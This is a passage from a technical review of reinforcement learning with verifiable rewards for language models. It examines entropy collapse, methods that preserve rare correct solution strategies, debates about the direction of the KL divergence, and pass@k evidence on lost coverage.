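where R is validation accuracy, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. At zero entropy the curve predicts a ceiling of b − a. After fitting it to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm, PRIME, all followed the same curve.

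Cui and colleagues describe the curve relating entropy to reward as the policy trading entropy for reward. The curve is impressive as a forecast for an ordinary run, but it is weaker evidence of causation, since two quantities that both change quickly at first and then level off will often fit a smooth curve. Some of the fall in entropy also comes from removing wrong answers. Cui and colleagues note that other base models and training on data from outside the current policy have produced different patterns.

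Entropy also depends on how the training algorithm clips updates. Clipping has separate limits for raising and lowering a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the upper limit increased entropy and removing the lower limit decreased it.

### Leaving out a few tokens

Cui and colleagues found that the usual ways of keeping entropy up did not help. An entropy bonus had little effect with a coefficient of 0.001 and made entropy explode at 0.01. At 0.005, it held entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over the other runs. A KL penalty toward the base model also stabilized entropy, but accuracy fell.

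The covariance between log-probability and advantage is the average of a score computed for each token in a batch. A token's score is its log-probability minus the batch average, multiplied by its advantage minus the batch average. In the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the mean score was 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens that score between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and drops their gradients. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens (0.2% for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B) and penalizes changes to their probabilities. The comparison below gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven mathematics benchmarks. It includes "clip-higher", a technique from *DAPO* that raises the upper clipping limit.

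| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. KL-Cov's largest gains were on the 32B model, from 21.8% to 36.8% on AIME 2024 and from 16.2% to 30.8% on AIME 2025. Clip-higher alone reached 35.6% on AIME 2024, most of KL-Cov's gain.

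Likely tokens with high advantages can't have the highest scores, although Cui and colleagues stress them in their summary of the mechanism. A log-probability is never above zero, so even a certain token's log-probability exceeds the batch average by only about the policy's entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an entropy of 0.37 for a model before training. With eight samples per problem, no advantage exceeds 2.65, so at that entropy a likely token in a correct answer scores below 1, the bottom of Clip-Cov's range. A token with probability 0.01 in a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 scores about 4.2. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov therefore seem to work mainly by protecting rare tokens in wrong answers from being suppressed. This could well preserve exploration, but it doesn't directly affect A's lead over B and C.

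Later results with these methods are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning runs, reports that Clip-Cov held entropy to a slow decline, from about 0.73 to 0.64, after other attempts had failed. Among the 7B models compared in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), KL-Cov had the best average accuracy, but the Clip-Cov run broke down. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as responses ran into the length limit, and when nearly every sample fails, any method has little reward signal to learn from.

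### Token entropy and the number of strategies

A model can lose strategies B and C without a visible change in its average token entropy. That average can also fall while every strategy survives, if the model only becomes more certain about formatting and stock phrases. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) proves that the covariance of Cui and colleagues splits exactly into separate contributions from groups of tokens, such as scaffolding and content, plus a term for the choice between groups, so we can't tell from the total alone which of these is changing.

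Token entropy still helps show where traces branch. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found in *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) that high-entropy regions tend to coincide with pivotal tokens, which determine or connect logical steps. But high entropy at such a token could reflect a choice between methods or only between the words "so" and "therefore".

Accuracy doesn't track entropy closely either. GTPO, one of the methods *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compares, drove training entropy close to zero early on, but its 7B model still scored 71.0% on MATH500. Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the entropy level their interventions produced and model performance.

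Lochab and colleagues measured what fraction of the mathematical expressions in a correct solution did not appear in the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. Averaged over the benchmarks, this was 0.182 for GRPO, 0.174 for KL-Cov and 0.154 with an entropy bonus. KL-Cov and the entropy bonus are designed to keep token entropy high, but they produced correct solutions that were slightly more alike than GRPO's. Distinct expressions are an imperfect measure of distinct strategies, but a more direct one than token entropy.

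An entropy bonus applies to wrong answers as well as correct ones, which may explain its poor showing. In the 20-output experiment, a stronger bonus kept the correct outputs balanced but moved probability to incorrect ones. Gai and colleagues found a related pattern on four tasks. They counted the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem and measured how an entropy bonus changed pass@8:

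| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the model combines given integers to reach a target number, and many different equations can be correct. The bonus helped only on tasks that allowed a lot of variety. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the result might explain why some researchers recommend raising entropy and others lowering it.

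Different measures of diversity can favor opposite settings. The Skywork report found that taking more gradient steps on each batch made entropy collapse faster. He and colleagues found that more passes over each batch produced more unique proofs, until a fourth pass made training unstable. Their explanation is that the first pass pushes common proofs to the clipping limit, after which only rare ones can still gain probability. The models and tasks differ, so the findings don't contradict each other, but someone who chose the number of updates per batch by entropy alone might reject the value that gives more distinct proofs.

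### Rewarding rare correct traces

Three proposed remedies change how the reward is divided among correct traces. The simplest is the unlikeliness reward of He and colleagues. It ranks the samples in a group by their probability under the current policy and reduces the reward for the more probable correct ones. A correct sample gets 0.75 if it is the most probable in the group and almost 1 if it is the least probable. Wrong samples still get zero.

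On hard problems, a discount of at most 25% is too small to offset A's advantage in frequency. The discount counteracts that advantage most when a problem is nearly solved and little accuracy is left to gain, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If correct and wrong samples are spread evenly through the ranking, the most probable correct samples fall below that average when more than about 86% of the group is correct, and the update makes them less probable. To avoid training on rarity alone, He and colleagues skip groups in which every sample is correct.

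During one pass through the 9,600 theorems, the initial model solved 7,707 and standard GRPO solved 7,860. Adding the unlikeliness reward raised this to 8,023, and a second pass over each batch raised it to 8,065. Training became more likely to raise the probability of rare correct proofs than of common ones, and the number of unique proofs fell at first but later recovered. Pass@1 and pass@2 dropped slightly. These runs also used a KL coefficient of 0.10 instead of 0.02. In a control run with only that change, pass@k no longer deteriorated at large k but did not improve substantially over the initial model, so the gain probably comes from the new reward.

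In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the method reached a pass@128 of 88.8% on held-out problems, compared with 87.5% for the version of the prover that DeepSeek itself trained with reinforcement learning. On the standard miniF2F test, the method scored 50.6% and DeepSeek's version scored 51.2%. Both differences are about the size of the reported error.

Differential smoothing, the method of Gai and colleagues, uses the log-probability itself instead of a rank:

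$$A_i^{\mathrm{DS}} = A_i + \begin{cases} -\gamma_p \log\pi(y_i\mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is correct}\\ +\gamma_n \log\pi(y_i\mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

Rare traces have more negative log-probabilities, so correct ones get a larger bonus and wrong ones get a larger penalty. This is meant to increase variety only among correct traces. For Countdown, γ_p was 0.03 and γ_n was 0.01.

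In the version they analyze, which has a KL penalty and uses the base model's log-probability, the bonus changes the optimum as well as the path toward it. At the optimum, each correct trace has a probability proportional to π₀(y)^(1 − γ_p/β). If γ_p is half of β and each strategy is treated as a single outcome, A, B and C would have shares of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15 instead of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. At γ_p = β, the shares would be equal, and above that the rarest strategy would become the most common.

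On Countdown, differential smoothing raised pass@k by about 4% over GRPO at every k. On five mathematics benchmarks, it raised pass@1 by 0.2% to 2.9% and pass@64 by 0.5% to 6.7%. It also did better than the unlikeliness reward on Countdown and MATH500. In an ablation, changing the advantages of both correct and wrong traces worked better than changing either alone.

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, sets an explicit target for the split. They begin from the observation that the standard objective is indifferent to how probability is divided among correct solutions, and add a term that isn't:

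$$\log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q).$$

Z is the pass rate, q is the policy's distribution over correct traces, and u is the uniform distribution over them. For any positive τ, the only optimum is a policy that is always correct and uses all correct traces equally often. Lochab and colleagues chose a forward KL for the KL term because the gradient of the reverse KL would weight each trace by its current probability, leaving rare traces with almost no influence.

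With τ = 0.2, the value used for the 1.5B model, a first step of size 1 in the running example would raise A's logit by 0.37, B's by 0.15 and C's by 0.09. The likelihood gradient would raise them by 0.45, 0.12 and 0.03. A's lead still grows at first, but more slowly, and it later reverses.

UCPO gives correct samples the same total advantage as GRPO but shifts some of it to the less probable ones. Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems without a KL penalty to the base model. The scores are percentages averaged over five benchmarks.

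| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 41.8 | 74.8 |
| | KL-Cov | 41.1 | 74.0 |
| | UCPO | 39.7 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 47.4 | 79.7 |
| | KL-Cov | 48.8 | 81.7 |
| | UCPO | 47.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 34.1 | 68.4 |
| | KL-Cov | 31.6 | 70.3 |
| | UCPO | 33.9 | 73.2 |

UCPO had the best pass@64 for all three models, but lost two points of pass@1 on the smallest. Its largest single gain over GRPO, 13 points on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-7B, is four problems out of 30. The share of distinct expressions in correct solutions was 0.215 with UCPO and 0.182 with GRPO, which is better evidence of variety than pass@64 alone. The experiments did not include the unlikeliness reward or differential smoothing.

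All three methods measure rarity by the probability of a trace, not of a strategy. An oddly worded version of A counts as rare, and so does a long one, because every extra token lowers a trace's probability. Taken literally, the formula for differential smoothing gives a correct trace of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3 a bonus of 1.8, and one twice as long a bonus of 3.6. UCPO's weights are inversely proportional to trace probability, so if one of four correct samples is far less probable than the rest, it gets a weight of 0.4 and the others get 0.2 each. A target that is uniform over all correct texts would also favor strategies that can be written out in many ways, even if the model already used them often. Protecting C specifically would require some way to detect that two traces use the same strategy.

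## Is the direction of the KL divergence to blame for the loss of diversity?

In the running example, the update rule and chance are enough to make strategy A take over. The usual, simpler explanation is that KL-penalized reward maximization minimizes a reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. GX-Chen and colleagues reject this explanation. Kruszewski and colleagues, as well as Dymetman, defend a version of it for models that cannot represent the target exactly.

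### The shape of the target

In a small demonstration, GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a table with a separate adjustable probability for every outcome to a target with two peaks. Training recovered both peaks under either direction of the KL divergence. They argue that a language model is more like this table than like the single Gaussian in textbook examples, so what matters is whether the target itself is diverse.

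For the tilted distribution, they answer this with a formula for any two outputs:

$$\log\frac{p_\beta(y_1)}{p_\beta(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

When two correct answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero, so the rarer one does not become more likely relative to the more common one. If the rewards differ, a small β magnifies the difference. With β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e^100, or about 10^43.

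Suppose recursion takes longer to write, so a length penalty lowers strategy B's reward by 0.1. At β = 0.1, the target ratio of A to B rises from 3.75 to about 10. At β = 0.01, it is about 83,000, so a policy that matched the target would almost never use B. If B's reward were instead 0.1 higher than A's, the two would be equally likely at β = 0.076, and B would dominate at smaller values. GX-Chen and colleagues tested for this kind of crossover in a simulation where the rarer of two peaks had the higher reward. The predicted switch was at β = 0.13, and the trained policy's preference changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

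This account convincingly explains collapse when correct answers earn different rewards, as they do under a learned reward model or a verifier combined with style and length penalties. With a plain verifier, it predicts no loss of strategies relative to the base model. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), is more careful about direction, stating that the penalty determines both the target's shape and the divergence that training minimizes.

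### A forward-KL penalty is not forward-KL training

Some researchers have tried to preserve diversity by reversing the KL penalty, which gives the objective

$$J_{\text{fwd}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi).$$

GX-Chen and colleagues show that this isn't the same as fitting a target under the forward KL. The difference is visible in the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{fwd}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big].$$

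The first term is reward maximization on the policy's own samples. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the base model's samples, including the wrong ones. Forward-KL training toward the tilted distribution would instead be supervised fine-tuning on that distribution's samples, which are mostly correct when β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for rewards in general, the gradient of J_fwd does not match the gradient of the forward KL to any fixed target.

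The reversed penalty also has a different optimum, βπ₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the running example at β = 0.1, this policy gives a wrong answer 5.8% of the time, compared with 0.007% under the usual penalty. A, B and C keep the ratio 15 to 4 to 1 in both cases, so at the optimum the reversed penalty does not make rare strategies more likely relative to common ones.

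A forward-KL penalty does retain one mass-covering property, since it grows without limit as the policy abandons anything the base model produces. But the effect is weak at common settings. With β = 0.001, letting the probability of strategy C fall from 0.02 to one in a million adds only 0.0002 to the weighted penalty, which a tiny gain in accuracy would offset. Switching the penalty from reverse to forward KL is therefore a weak test of whether forward-KL training preserves strategies. The stated direction of the penalty can also be wrong. GX-Chen and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and Munos suggesting that GRPO may have estimated the forward penalty when its designers meant to use the reverse one.

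### Printing 1 or 2

To test their account on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the model put it in the right format, and anything else earned 0. Most runs reached nearly the full reward. Across a range of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with the standard objective ended with the model printing only one of the two numbers. In most of these, that number was 1, which the base model already preferred.

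The experiment clearly shows that a model can collapse when both answers earn the same reward, but it is less clear that the target is responsible. If the base model almost never printed 2, the target contains almost only 1s. But "most" implies that some runs settled on 2, which cannot be the optimum because the target never favors 2 when the base model favors 1. Chance early in training, followed by the drift toward whichever answer is ahead, explains these runs better.

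GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the target, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, it takes the samples whose reward reaches a threshold and picks as its anchor z the one that is most probable under the base model. Every sample y above the threshold then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big[\log\pi_0(z) - \log\pi_0(y)\big],$$

and the other samples keep their original rewards. The bonus exactly offsets the base model's preference for the anchor, so the new optimum gives all high-reward outputs the same probability. In the running example at β = 0.1, with each strategy treated as one outcome, A would keep its reward of 1, B would get 1.13 and C would get 1.27, and the target would use each about a third of the time. Apart from a constant, this is the bonus that differential smoothing gives correct traces when its coefficient γ_p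 equals β. It also has the same weakness, because it equalizes texts and not strategies.

Many MARA runs on the task of printing 1 or 2 produced the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format. This shows that the modified objective works, but not why the original one failed, because a bonus for rarer answers also counteracts drift during training.

MARA gave smaller gains in the other tests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts with a learned reward model, then counted the distinct ideas in ten responses to the same prompt. The averages were 4.0 for both the untrained model and GRPO, 4.1 for MARA with the usual penalty, and 4.6 for MARA with the reversed one, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA showed no improvement over GRPO on a separate diversity measure based on text embeddings. In a drug-design task with a budget of 10,000 reward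 evaluations, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-reward molecules and the standard method found 6,569. None of these experiments measured the diversity of strategies in mathematical reasoning.

### Models that cannot represent the target

Kruszewski and colleagues agree that the target is diverse when the reward comes from a verifier. They attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence used to approximate that target with a restricted family of models. This explanation works only if a language model cannot match the filtered distribution that serves as the target.

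There is a good reason to think it often is. By Bayes' rule, the filtered distribution chooses its next token a after a text s with probability

$$p_*(a\mid s) = \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{V(s,a)}{V(s)},$$

where V is the chance that the base model will reach a correct answer from that point. To match this exactly, a model has to know at every token how likely each continuation is to succeed. For a difficult proof, that means recognizing from the opening lines which approaches will work. Dymetman cites proofs that, even for some simple verifiers, no model of this token-by-token kind can represent the filtered distribution. Memorizing one correct trace is much easier, because the model only needs to know the next token of that trace.

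When β is small, gains in accuracy outweigh the penalty for distorting proportions. So if the policy cannot reach the filtered distribution, Dymetman argues, training will favor policies that repeat a few correct outputs. This part of the argument is qualitative, and Dymetman illustrates it with an example small enough to compute exactly.

The outputs are the 27 three-digit sequences in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. The nine whose first and last digits match are correct. The base model can use both earlier digits to generate the last one, and it is correct about 35% of the time. The trained model is a bigram model, which can use only the previous digit, so it has to generate the last digit without using the first.

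Dymetman maximized the penalized reward by gradient ascent for a range of β. Entropy falls from about 3.1 when β is large and the penalty is strong to 0.04 as β shrinks. The filtered distribution has an entropy of 2.0, which is far higher than 0.04.

| β | entropy | most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
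| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The bigram family contains policies much closer to the filtered distribution than the collapsed policy is. The best one under the forward KL has a divergence of 1.0, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy. Dymetman also searched for the bigram policy with the smallest total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The smallest distance was 0.37, compared with about 0.67 for the collapsed policy. The pattern held for eight randomly generated base models.

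The best forward-KL policy is "closer", but it is correct only 39% of the time, hardly better than the base model, while the collapsed policy is almost always correct. Anyone who wants correct answers would have reason to prefer the collapsed policy. The model in this example can't have both accuracy and coverage, so the direction of the KL matters a great deal, and choosing coverage greatly reduces accuracy.

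The model's limits don't explain the whole collapse either. A bigram model that is always correct must work out the last digit from the middle one, so it can produce only one correct sequence for each middle digit, and at most three of the nine in total. For example, it can produce 000, 111 and 222 by copying the previous digit. Using all three in the base model's proportions keeps the policy closer to the base model than using 000 alone, so it earns a higher score at every β above zero. The bigram model's limits therefore account for the loss of six correct sequences. The other two, 111 and 222, are lost because gradient ascent fails to find this better policy, which a bigram model can approximate as closely as we like.

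### Flexible models can collapse too

Dymetman reports more direct evidence that the path taken during optimization matters. When the trained model could see both earlier digits, it could represent the filtered distribution, yet gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β. The gradients were exact, so sampling noise wasn't the cause. Starting from a solution found with a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. Dymetman attributes the collapse to the strong early push toward correctness, which carries the policy into a region where it repeats one output, before it can get near the filtered distribution.

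The running example shows why the penalty doesn't bring B back. With one logit per outcome and exact gradients, when the model reaches a pass rate of 0.99, B's probability is about 0.029, far below its target of 0.20. With β = 0.001, a step of size 1 on the penalty then raises B's logit by only 0.00006. The reward raised A's logit by 0.18 on the first step, about 3,000 times as much. The penalty's gradient on B's logit is also proportional to B's current probability, apart from a logarithmic factor, so it shrinks further as B becomes rarer.

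Under the forward KL to the filtered distribution, the same step would raise B's logit by 0.17, the difference between its target and current probabilities. The increase gets larger as B's probability falls. Dymetman also points out that the forward KL is convex in the logits of the bigram model, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The same holds for the larger table that conditions on both earlier digits.

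GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a flexible model has the same optimum under both directions of the KL divergence when the target is the same. But training may not reach that optimum equally well in both cases, because the direction determines how strongly training restores a strategy that the policy has nearly lost. The forward KL restores such a strategy more strongly, but it requires samples from the target that include its rare strategies.

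### Reinforcement learning often forgets less

Lambert notes that in experiments, reinforcement learning erases less of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning does. Lambert describes the opposite result as the naive expectation, which follows if the reverse KL abandons modes and the forward KL covers them. In one of these experiments, Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) trained models on one task and measured how much their average accuracy fell on others. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers written by a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the drops in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

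| Model | Trained on | fine-tuning: gain | fine-tuning: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
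| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues explain the reversal with Gaussians, using a target in which one peak represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. A policy that is a single Gaussian has to leave the old peak to learn the new one. Once it had learned the new task to a fixed standard, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under the forward KL and 0.70 under the reverse KL, as the textbook account predicts. A policy made of two Gaussians can leave one in place and move the other. Training with the reverse KL did roughly this, while training with the forward KL moved probability away from the old peak and reduced the overlap by 0.12.

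The textbook picture is more accurate than this suggests. Minimizing the forward KL trains a model to cover whatever the data contain, and in the simulation those data come only from the new peak. Fine-tuning on Countdown puzzles likewise includes no examples of the model's other abilities, so the loss does not penalize losing them.

The experiments with language models suggest that the source of the data matters more than the direction of the KL. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with plain REINFORCE, which doesn't use GRPO's advantages, learned less but also forgot little. Supervised fine-tuning caused far less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

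Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by separating two features of reinforcement learning, its use of the model's own samples and its use of wrong answers. Training only on the current model's correct samples retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that learned from both correct and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Each step of the correct-only method is likelihood training on the model's own output, so the label "mode-seeking" doesn't explain why it forgets so little.

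Shenfeld and colleagues also found that forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the base and trained models on the new task. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% for language models. In the small experiment, they could calculate which correct labels would keep the model closest to its starting point. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

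Chen and colleagues say that this relationship does not always hold in their setting, and one of their results is hard to reconcile with it. They fine-tuned models on the initial model's own correct answers. These answers are samples from the filtered distribution, which is the fully correct policy closest to the base model, yet the fine-tuned models still forgot a lot. This may be because they were trained on a finite set of texts at a high learning rate, which can move a model far from the distribution that produced the texts. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models then failed to match the gains on the new task.

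A model that forgets less doesn't necessarily keep more diversity on the training problems. In the running example, dropping the symmetry argument raises a fully correct policy's divergence from the base model only from 0.92 to 0.97. A model can therefore stay close to the base model and keep its other skills, yet still lose a rare way of solving the problem.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these claims are compatible because they concern different stages of the problem. The ratio formula describes the best possible policy, the bigram example mainly shows what a limited model does when it can't represent that policy, and the warm-start result shows that training can miss an optimum the model can represent. Two broader claims conflict, and neither holds in general. GX-Chen and colleagues say that the objective produces collapse regardless of the optimization algorithm, which is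 wrong for a plain verifier and a base model with several common strategies. Kruszewski and colleagues say that the true source of the lost diversity is the divergence, not the target, which is wrong when correct answers earn unequal rewards.

Kruszewski and colleagues suggest an experiment to separate the last two explanations, the model's limits and its training path. Their training method has a parameter, α, that sets the divergence, from the forward KL at 0 to the reverse KL at 1. They would raise α gradually during one run and compare the result with a run that used the high value throughout. If the gradual run kept more diversity, the training path would matter. If both runs ended up equally diverse, the best policy available to the model under the final divergence would be the more likely explanation.

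A sharper test compares two models on the penalized objective, the pass rate minus β times the KL from the base model, using problems with several known strategies. One model is trained by reinforcement learning from the start, and the other is first fine-tuned on a large sample of the base model's correct traces. If the fine-tuned model ends with more strategies and a higher score, the other run missed a better policy that the same network could represent, and the training path caused its loss of diversity. If the fine-tuned model loses strategies during reinforcement learning while its score rises, the network's limits become the better explanation. Losing strategies without any gain in score would point to drift and sampling noise.

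The choice of β would matter because at 0.001 the filtered distribution's lead over a policy that always uses A is too small to measure easily, while at 0.05 it is about 0.014. Repeating the test with a reward difference of 0.1 between two correct strategies would show how much the target adds to the collapse.

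## Does reinforcement learning raise pass@1 and shrink pass@k?

Most of the evidence that RLVR has a downside comes from pass@k. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. Training raised pass@1, but the base models gained more from extra samples and, with enough of them, solved more of the problems. Later measurements mostly show the same pattern, but they differ on how large the loss is and whether training also adds abilities.

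### The curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, along with RLVR versions that other groups had released. They drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The base models overtook the trained ones at values of k in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the strongest trained models led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind at larger values of k.

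The pattern was similar for programming, with 7B and 14B models, and for mathematics problems with images, with a 7B model. In these two areas the "base" was an already fine-tuned model, because RLVR on a raw pretrained model is less stable there.

The starting and trained models solved mostly the same problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In one block of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

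Several of these trained models came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which reports that the same kind of training raised pass@k by 10 to 30 points. The paper presents this as strong evidence that RLVR does more than rerank responses. Both results can be right if the gains come at values of k below the crossing point.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition-style problems from Omni-MATH, with eight samples per problem and no KL penalty. These runs are more informative than the released models because they show when the loss in pass@k appears. The table gives percentages for GRPO.

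| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in held-out accuracy, with almost none of the loss in coverage. Over the next 300 steps, held-out pass@1 rose by only 3 points while pass@256 fell by more than 4. By the end, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 held-out problems than the base model.

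The same experiment compared GRPO with five other algorithms: PPO, RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and DAPO. On the held-out problems, their pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, all six matched or slightly exceeded the base model. Yue and colleagues' claim that base models consistently outperform RL-trained models at large k is therefore too strong for their own short runs, though it fits the longer GRPO run.

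They also argue that RLVR adds no new reasoning, because everything the trained model writes was already likely under the base model. To test this, they used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Low perplexity means that a model gives a text a high probability for its length. They sampled 16 responses to each of two AIME problems from the trained 7B model. The base model's perplexity on these responses matched the lower end of its range for its own responses.

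This shows that the trained model's typical output is ordinary by the base model's standards. It can't show that the base model could have reached every solution. It covers only two problems, and testing more wouldn't settle the question, because perplexity averages over tokens and a single decisive step hardly affects it. If the base model gave one key step in a thousand-token solution a probability of one in a million, the perplexity of the whole solution would rise by about 1.4%.

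Distillation had a different effect from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. The base model's coverage therefore does not limit what the same network can learn.

### Problems gained and problems lost

An average pass@k can hide a lot of turnover, since a trained model may solve ten new problems and fail ten that the base model solved. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sort each problem by whether the base model, the trained model, both or neither produced at least one sample that passes the check. Since no text has a probability of exactly zero, they count a problem as solvable only if a sample passes within a fixed number of attempts. For the first five models below, that number was 4,096 or 8,192 on mathematics and at least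 1,024 elsewhere. For OLMo, which was tested only on mathematics, it was 256.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
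| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but not always by a convincing margin. A problem that a model solves on average once in 4,096 attempts has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 4,096 samples, so some problems switch columns by luck. If the two models were equally able, each switch would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A split at least as uneven as Phi-4's 16 gains to 23 losses would then occur about one time in three, and one at least as uneven as OLMo's 83 to 104 about one time in seven. ProRL's split of 48 to 175 is far too uneven to be explained by chance.

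The models also lost few of the problems their base models could solve. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 7%, the two 7B models lost 2% to 3%, and the two 14B models lost about 1%. The training recipes differ too much to show that size caused the difference, but these figures are still a reason not to assume that large models lose as much as small ones.

The models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, and the cost of RLVR keeps most academic studies below that size. Extending the finding to the frontier systems of late 2026 would require the same comparison on them, with thousands of samples from each model before and after reinforcement learning. No such comparison shows whether the finding holds for those systems.

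Wu and colleagues also followed a 1.5B model through 300 steps of training with DAPO. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. The model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 at step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 at step 300. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, coverage rose slightly above its starting level partway through training, then ended below it. On AMC 2023, it never changed. Most of the loss in coverage came late in training, as in the Omni-MATH runs.

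Newer results are mixed. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which proposes a modified form of GRPO, reports that a model trained with ordinary GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve, but newly solved 5.4%.

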